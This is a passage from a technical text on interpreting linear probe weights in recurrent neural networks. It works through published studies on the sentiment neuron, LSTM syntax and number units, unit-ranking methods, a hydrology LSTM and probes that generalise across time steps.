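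4. Do the same for the k units at the bottom of the ranking and for many random sets of k units.
5. Plot the test scores against k, together with the score of the full state.

The comparison sets matter as much as the top units. Suppose again that each unit carrying number encodes it as +1 or −1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, and that all other units contain only noise. The table gives the best possible probe's accuracy on each set, in per cent.

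| How the state carries number | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 65 | Random 65 | Bottom 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one unit, without noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 50 |
| In 65 units, each with noise | 63 | 85 | 99.6 | 80 | 50 |
| In all 650 units, each with noise | 63 | 85 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The top-k scores are the same whether 65 units carry information about number or all 650 do. Someone who plotted only that curve could report "65 number units" in a network where any 65 units would have scored as well.

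The start of the curve can reveal suppressor units. In the example where ten units carry number mixed with a disturbance and an eleventh carries only the disturbance, the eleventh ranks first even after standardising. A probe refitted to it alone is correct 50% of the time. Adding one carrier raises accuracy to 84%, and using all eleven units raises it to 99.9%. A curve that starts at chance and then jumps suggests that the top unit got its weight by cancelling noise. Scoring each unit alone can also reveal this and takes little computation.

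If the top fifty units are near-copies carrying the same signal, the curve stays flat from the first to the fiftieth and rises only when a unit with new information is added. The k units with the highest rank are therefore often not the best set of k units. Testing every set to find the best one is infeasible, since there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose ten units from 650.

Researchers have selected a fixed number of top-ranked units, the top units that make up a set share of the total absolute weight, or the units whose weights lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the average. All of these selections depend on the choice of penalty. A cut-off with a clearer meaning is the smallest k for which a probe refitted on the top k units comes within, say, one percentage point of the full-state probe's accuracy on the validation set.

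### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found the best-known unit identified from a probe's weights. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran it over labelled reviews, took the tanh of the cell state at the end of each, and fitted a logistic probe with a lasso penalty to predict whether the review was positive. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, and on closer inspection found one that was highly predictive of sentiment by itself.

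On the IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test set correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that a single number held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated text, which produced positive or negative reviews respectively, although the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence.

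The two scores show that the other 4,095 units add little to this one, but that would also be true if those units carried the same information. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion about where the information is. Testing that requires removing the unit and refitting the probe. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with Radford and colleagues' network on four sets of reviews. They split the data differently, so their IMDB scores differ slightly from the originals. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

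| Units in the probe | SST (film) | MR (film) | CR (products) | IMDB (film) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on SST accuracy rose by 0.11 points. The remaining units were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone on all four datasets.

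Donnelly and Roegiest then fitted 1,000 probes, each to 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them beat the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of their distribution. We would expect only about 24 of the 1,000 sets to include the sentiment unit, so its inclusion can't explain this result. They also removed units cumulatively from the highest weight to the lowest, and the probe still matched the sentiment unit when about 100 units were left. That result is harder to interpret because they don't specify whether they sorted by absolute weight. If they sorted by signed weight, the last 100 units would have been the ones with the most negative weights, and those units may be very informative.

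I would not call the original finding a mistake on this evidence.

A single unit that does nearly as well as a hundred random ones is unusual, though Donnelly and Roegiest found a few others that rivalled it. But the network also stores plenty of information about sentiment in other units, and a lasso probe tends to hide this duplication.

The ranking also depends on when one reads the state, because units that respond to the latest words rank higher when the probe uses only the last step. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, the accuracy of the probe on the final cell state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. With "Terrible" it fell to 72.16%. A probe on the cell state averaged over all time steps stayed at about 89% in both cases, and it had large weights on more units. These results fit Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit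 as a running estimate of the review's local sentiment.

### Syntactic depth and subject number in one LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues used probe weights more cautiously, to choose units for further tests. They wanted to know how an LSTM tracks sentence structure between a subject and its verb. They labeled each word with the number of syntactic nodes open at that point, which are roughly the phrases that have begun but not yet ended. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the counts are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3 and 4.

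Because this depth tends to grow with a word's position, Lakretz and colleagues sampled words evenly from every combination of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8, which gave them 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences. A ridge probe on the hidden values of all 1,300 units in both layers reached an R² of 0.85 on held-out data. Adding word frequency as a predictor made almost no difference.

The weights averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0786. Lakretz and colleagues selected the units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the average (beyond about ±0.24). All of these "syntax units" were in the second layer. The cut-off is a convention, and if 1,300 weights followed a normal distribution, three or four would pass it by chance.

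Because correlations among the units can affect the weights, Lakretz and colleagues checked the selection by setting all the syntax units to zero at once and measuring how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. For comparison, they did the same to 1,000 random sets of units of the same size. Removing the syntax units reduced accuracy significantly more than removing random sets in four of five tests with a noun between subject and verb, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.034, while the fifth p-value was 0.052. A simple correction for running five tests would require a p-value below 0.01, and only the test with sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy" met that threshold. The evidence for the group as a whole is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

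The most convincing result is for unit 1150, which had one of the highest weights in the group. Its cell value rises from the subject until the verb and then drops abruptly, even when two relative clauses with their own verbs come in between. The probe was trained to predict depth, but this behaviour fits a narrower description, that the main subject has appeared and its verb has not. A unit can rank high for one property because it carries a related one. The other syntax units showed no pattern that Lakretz and colleagues could easily interpret.

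Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to units 776 and 988, which carry grammatical number over long distances. Its connections to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and those to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is active, these connections push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep the subject's number and later nouns don't overwrite it.

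Lakretz and colleagues found units 776 and 988 by setting each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and testing the model's verb choices, not by reading probe weights. They were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when a noun between the subject and verb differed in number from the subject. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a loss of less than 10%.

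| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets… | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet… | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets… | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet… | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

The network relies on unit 776 for plural subjects and on unit 988 for singular ones. Their gates preserve the subject's number until the verb, much as expected of a memory unit, except that the input gate closes only partly on the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this allows for compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

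Removing unit 776 or unit 988 hardly affected performance on easier sentences, such as "the boy probably greets the guy", so other units had to encode grammatical number too. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Like those two units, they have output connections that clearly separate singular from plural verbs. Ablating all ten together hurt performance on the easier sentences more than ablating random sets of ten (p < 0.01).

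At the subject, each short-range unit alone predicted number with an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.9. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random plural example above a random singular one, so guessing scores 0.5. Lakretz and colleagues then applied the probes trained at the subject to later words, in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. After the second noun, the short-range units' AUC fell to zero, meaning that the probes ranked every pair the wrong way round, because the units had switched to the second noun's number. Units 776 and 988 kept predicting the subject's number correctly.

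A ranking for subject number at "boys" would therefore have at least twelve good candidates, and the two that still matter at the verb would be unlikely to stand out. Ranking the units at "car" would better separate those two units from the rest, as long as the two nouns have the same number in half of the sentences. If the nouns always differ in number, a probe can put weights of the opposite sign on the short-range units and decode the subject's number perfectly from the other noun's.

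### One ranking for many labels

A probe for subject number has one weight per unit, but a probe for part of speech has one per unit for every tag. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, devised a way to turn such a table of weights into a single ranking. They studied LSTM translation and language models, and fitted a probe with the elastic-net loss

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

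where $l_i$ is the tag of word $x_i$, $\theta$ contains the weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control the strength of the lasso and ridge penalties. They set both to $10^{-5}$, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech only from 94.01% to 93.40%.

The ranking method sorts the units for each tag by absolute weight and selects the top ones that together account for a small percentage of that tag's total absolute weight. The units selected for any tag go at the top of the list. The method then raises the percentage step by step, appending any new units each time, until every unit is ranked.

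Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the original probe and set all but the selected units to zero. In the retraining test, they fitted a new probe to the selected units. The table gives accuracy in per cent for English parts of speech.

| Model and test | All units | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, masking | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
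| Translation, retraining | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Language model, masking | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 72.4 | 24.7 |
| Language model, retraining | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 89.4 | 79.2 |

Masking makes the ranking look far better than retraining does. This is almost guaranteed, because the bottom units are those to which the probe gave the smallest weights, so it gets little signal when only they remain. Retraining lets the probe give them larger weights, and the bottom 20% of the translation model's units then come within four points of the top 20%. Dalvi and colleagues conclude from this that the information is spread across the network but concentrated in the top units. A comparison with random sets of units would have shown how much of the gap comes from good units at the top and how much from unusually poor ones at the bottom.

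Averaged over the properties, the top 10% of units outperformed the bottom 10% by 12.8 points in the translation model and 25.5 in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that translation models spread information more widely. But they note that their translation model processed sentences in both directions and their language model in only one. If each direction had its own units, 10% of the language model's units was also a smaller set, and smaller sets usually differ more in quality.

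A larger concern is that probes trained on the full states did little better than a baseline that guesses each word's most frequent tag. In English, the baseline was correct 91.6% of the time, and the probes improved on it by only 1.3 to 1.9 points. For French parts of speech, the language model's probe did slightly worse than the baseline. Much of the information that such a ranking locates may therefore be the identity of the current word.

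The same caution applies to their counts of units per tag. They counted the units that made up a quarter of a tag's total weight and found several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but fewer than ten for the end of a sentence and only a couple for months. A category with twelve words needs few units if those units simply respond to the individual words. The ten words that most activated the "month" unit in one model included nine months and "presidential". *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied elastic-net probes to transformers, where interjections similarly took fewer units than verbs.

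Dalvi and colleagues also ranked units without any labels, by how strongly each correlated with its best match in a separately trained network. Removing the top 50 units in this ranking lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing units in order of their part-of-speech ranking did less damage, so the units that best predict a linguistic label aren't necessarily the ones the network depends on most.

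Several of the top units in the label-free ranking tracked a word's position in the sentence, and the probe weights picked out the same units. Similarly, Shi, Knight and Yuret found in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016) that a collection of units in a recurrent translation system learns to control the length of the translation.

### When the probe flatters the ranking

The height of a top-k curve depends on the probe as well as the ranking. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) argues that researchers had confused probe quality with ranking quality by testing each ranking only with the probe that produced it. A strong probe can make a poor ranking look good, and a weak probe can do the opposite.

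To separate them, Antverg and Belinkov combined different probes and rankings. They used two multilingual transformers, M-BERT and XLM-R, and predicted grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense from 768 units per layer. Counting nine languages, 13 properties and three layers, and leaving out combinations that do not exist, they had 156 cases. They compared three rankings:

- by the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did, but averaging each unit's absolute weights over the labels
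- by adding units one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations (the Gaussian probe)
- by the difference between a unit's average activations for different labels, which needs no probe

For a property with two labels, the last ranking uses the same differences in averages as an activation pattern computed directly from the labels. The weights were averaged because Dalvi and colleagues' procedure gives every tag an equal share of the top places. If one of two tags has ten important units and the other has two, the second tag would fill three of the top ten places with unimportant units. But averaging can lower the rank of a unit that matters a great deal for one tag and not at all for the others.

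They tested the linear and Gaussian probes on up to 150 units, taken in the order of each ranking, in the reverse of each ranking, and in random order. In almost half of the cases, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe did better with random or even reversed units than the other probe did with its own top units.

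The Gaussian probe sometimes outperformed the linear one. It was also less selective, which suggests that it memorised which words went with which label. Memorising helped most with parts of speech, where common words such as pronouns have fixed tags. In other cases, few units had normally distributed activations, and the Gaussian probe sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label. Neither outcome depended on which units ranked highest.

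Comparisons between rankings therefore have to use the same probe. With the probe fixed, all three rankings generally did better than random order, so the weights contained information about which units matter. But for small sets, the linear probe was more accurate with the units chosen by the Gaussian method than with the units it weighted most heavily. Its own ranking was better only for larger sets. This is likely because the weights were fit on all 768 units together, and a unit that is useful alongside all the others may contribute little in a set of ten.

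Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model used the selected units. They shifted the top units from their average value for one label towards their average for another, with larger shifts for higher-ranked units, and checked which word the model then predicted. They counted a success when only the property of the word changed, as when "makes" became "made". The table gives the success rates in the last layer of M-BERT at the point where changing more units helped little, with the number of changed units in brackets.

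| Property | Linear probe weights | Gaussian | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Ranking by the difference in averages worked best in most of the M-BERT cases, although it had usually been the worst for decoding. In XLM-R, it worked about as well as ranking by probe weights. Part of its advantage may come from the test, which moves each unit by a multiple of the difference between its averages, so this ranking selects the units that move furthest. When Antverg and Belinkov set units to zero instead, they found no clear differences between the rankings. The Gaussian ranking's fall from first place to last is harder to attribute to the test, and it supports their main point that the best units for decoding need not be the ones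 the model uses.

These results come from transformers, but the same confusion between probe and ranking would arise with an LSTM. It affects the findings of Radford and colleagues and of Lakretz and colleagues less, because both groups also changed the selected units and observed the network's output.

### Snow and soil water in a river-flow model

Lees and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict river flow, and its probes predict physical quantities. One can therefore compare a highly ranked unit with how snow or soil water should behave, a check that most language models don't allow. In the snow probe, the highly weighted cell that follows the winter snow, cell 48, also changes very little in summer, when there is no snow, and there would be no reason to expect this from a suppressor unit.

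A probe can also match a seasonal curve by accident, because temperature, rain, snow and soil moisture all vary with the seasons. Lees and colleagues ran two controls for their soil moisture probes. In one, they trained the probe to predict the soil moisture of a different catchment, and in the other they shifted the data by 180 days. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual soil moisture.

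| Soil layer | Original | Different catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The probes lose accuracy in both controls, but the correlations with a different catchment remain high. For the top layer, the share of variance explained (the squared correlation) is 77% with the correct catchment and 52% with the wrong one. About two thirds of the probe's success could therefore come from weather that much of Britain shares. A large weight in this probe may mark a cell that follows the regional wet and dry seasons more than the water in one catchment.

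Lees and colleagues write that the probe describes 84% of the variance in snow depth, but 0.84 is the correlation, so the probe explains about 71% of the variance. For comparison, the R² of 0.85 for syntactic depth in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92.

Even physical labels can contain errors. The soil moisture values came from a weather reanalysis, which is itself a model. When Lees and colleagues used satellite-based estimates instead, the probe's median correlation with them was 0.64. The two sets of estimates had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so some of the probe's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

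The probes also tracked changes in soil moisture better than its level. A single probe for all 669 catchments has one constant, and its predictions fluctuated around the national average even in catchments that were much drier. Giving each catchment its own constant largely solved this, as did using a small nonlinear probe. The weights therefore mostly reflect which cells follow wetting and drying over time, and a cell that stores how wet a catchment usually is could rank low.

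Refitting the snow probe to cell 48 alone, and then to all the other cells, would show whether cell 48 resembles the sentiment unit, which was nearly sufficient by itself but easy to replace. With 64 cells, there are only 2,016 pairs, so it would also be possible to score every pair. Pairs are worth trying because the LSTM could represent a process as the difference between two cells, as Lees and colleagues point out. Both cells would then have large weights, but neither might look much like snow when plotted alone.

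## Following information across time steps

A ranking of units applies only to the states the probe was trained on. The ten units that best predict the subject's number at "boys" may not be the ones that encode it at "car". To follow number from the subject to the verb, a researcher must decide how the probe treats the steps in between, and this choice determines what its weights mean.

### Three designs

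The table uses Lakretz and colleagues' 2,400 sentences, with five steps before the verb and 650 units.

| Design | What the probe receives | Weights | What a large weight suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One state at a time, from any step (12,000 rows of 650 numbers) | 650 | The unit helps in the same way at many steps |
| Per step | States from a single step (2,400 rows of 650 numbers, for each of five probes) | 5 × 650 | The unit helps at that step, given the other units at that step |
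| Stacked | All five states of a sentence joined end to end (2,400 rows of 3,250 numbers) | 3,250 | The unit helps at that step, given all the units at all the steps |

The per-step and stacked designs both produce a grid of units by steps, so their maps look alike. But each per-step probe uses the state from only one step, while a stacked probe can combine states from several. For example, a stacked probe can subtract the previous step's state from the current one, and its weights then describe that subtraction.

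A pooled probe has the most rows per weight and is the natural choice if the code stays fixed. If the code changes, the pooled weights are a compromise between steps. A stacked probe can test whether the whole sequence of states holds more information than any single state, but it needs far more data. With 3,250 weights and 2,400 sentences, least squares has no unique solution even if every sentence is different.

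All three designs need a sensible definition of "step". In natural text the subject may be the second word or the ninth, so counting steps from the subject makes more sense than counting from the start of the sentence.

### Testing each probe at every step

A probe trained at one time step can also be tested at others. For example, a probe trained at "boys" can be tested, without refitting, on the states at "near", "the" and "car". King and Dehaene (2014) describe this method for recordings of brain activity in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, with electrodes or sensors in place of units. Testing every probe at every one of $T$ steps gives a $T \times T$ table of scores, called the temporal generalisation matrix. In their convention, each row is a training step and each column is a test step, so the diagonal holds the ordinary per-step scores.

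They simulated several kinds of activity to see what matrix each would produce.

| Simulated activity | Temporal generalisation matrix |
|---|---|
| One pattern stays active | Square block of high scores |
| Different patterns follow one another | High scores only on or near the diagonal |
| A pattern disappears and later returns | High scores on the diagonal, plus patches far from it |
| A pattern reverses its sign | Patches below chance |
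| A pattern slowly grows stronger | Slightly lopsided block, with better scores when training on strong signals and testing on weak ones than the other way round |

The first three kinds have the same scores on the diagonal, so testing each per-step probe only at its own step cannot distinguish a lasting memory from a chain of short-lived ones. *From Thought to Action* (2025), which decoded letters and words from people's brain activity as they produced language, makes the same point about slow and fast codes. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) still uses the basic rule that a square means a static code and a diagonal means a changing one, applying it to phonemes, syllables and words decoded from brain recordings.

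A changing code can be useful. In *From Thought to Action*, the matrix for letters was diagonal, and the proposed explanation is that moving each letter to a new pattern keeps it from interfering with the next one. A linear readout can then pick out a single letter even though several are active at once. A recurrent network that has to remember a list must also keep its items from interfering with one another.

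King and Dehaene recommend AUC over accuracy for these matrices, and for recurrent networks the difference can be large. Suppose a unit stores number as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, but also rises by 0.5 with every word. Six words later, its two possible values are 4 and 2. A probe trained at the start, with its threshold at 0, now labels every sentence plural, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUC is still 1 because the code for number hasn't changed, and every plural sentence still ranks above every singular one.

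They also require held-out data for every cell of the matrix, including those off the diagonal. For an LSTM, splitting the data by sentence meets this requirement.

### A code that rotates

A small example shows how badly a fixed probe can do when the information never weakens. Two units carry number $s$, which is +1 or −1, along a direction that turns by 30° at each step:

$$h_t = s \begin{pmatrix} \cos(30°\,t) \\ \sin(30°\,t) \end{pmatrix} + \text{noise}$$

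The noise in the two units is independent and has a standard deviation of 0.5. A plain recurrent network could produce such a code if $W$ were a rotation matrix and $f$ had little effect. A probe fitted at step 0 has weights proportional to (1, 0), so at step $t$ it picks up only $\cos(30°\,t)$ of the signal.

| Steps after training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal the probe picks up | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
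| Accuracy | 98% | 96% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

A probe refitted at any of these steps is 98% accurate. The original probe performs at chance three steps from where it was fitted. Six steps away it is almost always wrong, which requires as much information as being almost always right. The accuracy matrix has a band of high scores around the diagonal, then bands below chance, then high scores again twelve steps away.

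A probe pooled over a full cycle of twelve steps predicts grammatical number no better than chance. For each step at which plural subjects shift the state in one direction, there is another at which they shift it in the opposite direction, so the average covariance of each unit with number is zero, and so are the least-squares weights.

Pooling over half a cycle is more misleading, because it partly works. Over steps 0 to 5, the best pooled direction lies at 75°, in the middle of the range. The probe's accuracy at the six steps is 70%, 92%, 97%, 97%, 92% and 70%. The state carries the subject's number equally well at every step, but the rise and fall in accuracy makes it look as if the network gradually encodes the number and then loses it.

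Trained networks do something similar, if less regular. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (Lei, Ito and Bashivan, 2024) studies plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs trained on N-back tasks. The network receives a series of six objects and must output whether the current one matches the one $N$ steps earlier in location, identity or category. It must therefore retain information about earlier objects while new ones arrive.

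Linear decoders fitted when an object appeared did poorly at later steps. They improved somewhat at the step where the network had to recall the object, so the code had partly returned towards its original form. Decoders for a newly seen object, however, worked almost equally well wherever in the sequence the object appeared. Lei and colleagues conclude that the networks store objects by age, with the newest object encoded along one set of directions and moved to another set when the next object arrives.

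They then asked whether a rotation could turn the decoders for one step into those for another. Each property had several weight vectors at each step, such as one for each of four locations, and they found the rotation and scaling that best aligned the vectors from the two steps. The rotated decoders were nearly as accurate as freshly fitted ones. A rotation fitted for one object also worked for other objects of the same age, but a rotation fitted at one step did not work at the next.

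The evidence for rotation is a little weaker than it sounds. A rotation can align four weight vectors with four others whenever the angles within each set are similar, which is likely if the network treats all four locations alike. For subject number the test would show nothing, because any single weight vector can be rotated onto any other. The failure at the next step is also hard to interpret. Fitting a rotation to a few vectors in a space of 256 or 512 units doesn't determine what it does in directions those vectors don't span. If the code has moved into new directions by the next step, the old rotation will fail there even if the network applies the same transformation each time. The experiment does establish that the directions change, so a map of one step's weights would be a poor guide to the weights at other steps.

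### Weights that move while the code stays put

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the code has changed when only the probe has. Suppose that at two time steps, plural and singular subjects differ by 1 in unit 1 and not at all in unit 2, so the class difference is (1, 0) at both steps. Each unit has noise with variance 1. The noise is independent between units at the first step and has a correlation of 0.8 at the second.

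The best linear weights are the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the class difference. At the first step this gives (1, 0). At the second it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 \\ -2.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight vector has turned by about 39°. Unit 2 has become a suppressor unit, and a per-step map would show number spreading from unit 1 to unit 2, even though the activation pattern stays at (1, 0).

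This happens all the time in a recurrent state, because "noise" here means everything else the state carries. At "near", sentences differ in their preposition, and at "car" they differ in their second noun, so the correlations between units change with each word even if the units that hold number don't change.

The matrix of scores has the same problem. With normally distributed noise, the first probe is 69% accurate at both steps, while the second is 80% accurate at its own step and 65% at the first. If the noise correlation instead goes from 0.99 at one step to −0.99 at the other, each probe is 99.98% accurate at its own step and only 60% at the other. The scores off the diagonal are then close to chance, even though the class difference is (1, 0) at both steps.

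The example shows that when two decoders each work at their own time but not at the other's, the active groups of neurons or units aren't necessarily different. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* gives the usual interpretation, which is that such a result suggests significantly different groups of neurons are active.

An AUC clearly below 0.5 is stronger evidence, because it means that the class difference itself has changed, as it does in the rotating code. If the class difference $\delta$ is the same at both steps, the first step's weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and they separate the class means at the second step by $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$, which is always positive because $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix. With normally distributed noise, a change in the correlations can therefore push the AUC towards 0.5 but never below it.

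A direct check is to subtract the average state for singular subjects from the average for plural subjects at each step, then measure the angle between these class differences at different steps. With 650 units, sampling error alone produces sizeable angles. Splitting the sentences into two halves and measuring the angle between the halves' class differences at the same step shows how large an angle to expect from sampling error.

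### Weight on a step that holds nothing

Stacked probes have a version of the suppressor problem in time. Take one LSTM cell with its forget gate at 0.9 and its input gate open:

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + x_t$$

The inputs $x_t$ are independent of each other, and we want to know where the network stores $x_t$. Rearranging the equation gives $x_t = c_t - 0.9\,c_{t-1}$, so a stacked probe can recover the input perfectly with a weight of 1 on $c_t$ and −0.9 on $c_{t-1}$.

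$c_{t-1}$ holds no information about $x_t$ because it is computed before $x_t$ arrives. The probe uses $c_{t-1}$ to remove the old content from $c_t$. The table compares the stacked weights with how much of $x_t$ each cell value predicts by itself.

| Cell value | Weight in the stacked probe | $R^2$ from this value alone |
|---|---|---|
| $c_{t-1}$ | −0.9 | 0 |
| $c_t$ | 1 | 0.19 |
| $c_{t+1}$ | 0 | 0.15 |
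| $c_{t+2}$ | 0 | 0.12 |

The map wrongly has a large weight one step too early, and zeros at later steps where the cell still holds a fading trace of the input. Standardising doesn't change the map, because the cell has the same variance at every step. Deleting $c_{t-1}$ from the probe's input would seem to support the mistaken map, since $R^2$ drops from 1 to 0.19.

Anyone using a stacked probe can check whether it is cancelling old content. If weights show where information is stored, then in text with varied openings they should be near zero at the steps before the subject, because the network's state can't yet contain the subject's number, except for what the opening words reveal. Substantial weights there show that the probe is cancelling old content, and it is probably doing the same at later steps. Per-step scores are a safer way to find out when information is present, because each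 score uses the state from only one step, with no earlier state to subtract.

### How one LSTM carries the subject's number

Giulianelli and colleagues used both pooled and per-step probes on an LSTM language model. They focused on sentences with an attractor, a noun that comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. They separated sentences by whether the model assigned higher probability to the correct or the incorrect verb form.

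They first trained ten pooled probes on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. The probes scored up to 91% on correctly handled sentences, but all ten did much worse on the other sentences.

| Layer | $h$ | $c$ | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, wrong verb preferred | 57% | 58% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| Drop from correct sentences, in points | 17 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
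| Second, wrong verb preferred | 62% | 65% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| Drop from correct sentences, in points | 28 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 27 |

The second layer's scores fall further because they start higher. The differences between components on the wrong sentences are too small to interpret, since each test set had only 50 to 100 sentences.

The pooled probes did best at or just after the subject and at the verb. This is expected, because the network has just read a word whose form shows the number. At the verb, a probe needs no memory of the subject. Between the subject and the verb, the scores were lower, yet the model usually went on to choose the right verb. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network still had the information but represented it differently.

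The pooled curve is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether its training sentences contained attractors. It describes the sentences as unrestricted in this respect, but labels them with its code for sentences without attractors. If they contained none, a probe could have learned to detect whether the latest noun was singular or plural, and it would then fail after an attractor for reasons unrelated to the network's memory.

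The per-step probes avoid this because all the sentences used had an attractor three words after the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe on the second layer's cell state at each position, from the subject at step 0 to the verb at step 6, and tested each probe at every position. Their matrix has the training steps as columns, the reverse of King and Dehaene's convention.

On sentences the network handled correctly, the probes trained at the subject and at the verb transferred poorly to other steps. The probes trained at steps 1 to 5 transferred well to one another's steps, with a slight dip at the attractor, and the one from step 4 did best overall. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the network represents number in at least two ways, with a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" code afterwards.

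The block from step 1 to step 5 is the more convincing half of the evidence. An attractor always has the opposite number to the subject, so a probe trained at step 3 could have scored well by reading the attractor's number and reversing it. But a probe that did this would be wrong nearly every time at steps 1 and 2, before the attractor appears. The actual probe wasn't, so it must have relied on information the state carried throughout.

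The poor transfer from the subject is more ambiguous. It fits the short-range units that Lakretz and colleagues found in this language model, which track the most recent noun. But the matrix shows accuracy rather than AUC, so a general drift of the cell state after the subject could explain some of it. A change in the correlations between units could explain more. Comparing the class differences at steps 0 and 4 would help distinguish these explanations.

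On sentences where the model preferred the wrong verb, the probes scored below chance at steps 4 and 5. Since the label has only two values, this suggests that the cell state held the attractor's number in the place where it normally stores the subject's. We would also expect this because the sentences were chosen for the model's wrong verb preference. Giulianelli and colleagues write that the state no longer contains any information at those steps, but in that case the scores should be near chance, not below it.

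More surprisingly, the sentences the network got wrong already had lower scores at the subject and one step later, before any attractor appeared. The error apparently began when the network first stored the number, so Giulianelli and colleagues tried correcting the state at that point.

They trained four probes on the hidden and cell states of both layers. After the model had read the subject, they paused it, applied the probes, and shifted the activations slightly in the direction that would reduce each probe's error. For a logistic probe with the usual cross-entropy loss, the shift is

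$$h \leftarrow h + 0.5\,(y - \hat{p})\,w$$

where $y$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and $\hat{p}$ is the probe's probability of plural. If the probe is already confident and right, the state barely moves. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

| Test sentences | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

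The test set has 41 original sentences, each with nine variants that replace the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. An increase from 78.1% to 85.4% on the originals therefore means 35 correct sentences instead of 32. If the correction fixed three sentences and broke none, a gain like that would occur one time in eight if each change were equally likely to help or hurt. The variants provide better evidence, with a net gain of 18 sentences out of 369, though they share the structures of the 41 originals.

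In the paper's example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model at first slightly preferred "suggest". The correction barely changed the log-probability of "suggests", from −5.75 to −5.69, but lowered that of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44. The other words' probabilities hardly moved. Probes at later steps also became more accurate, as did probes on the gates, which Giulianelli and colleagues had not changed. The network itself evidently carried the corrected grammatical number forward.

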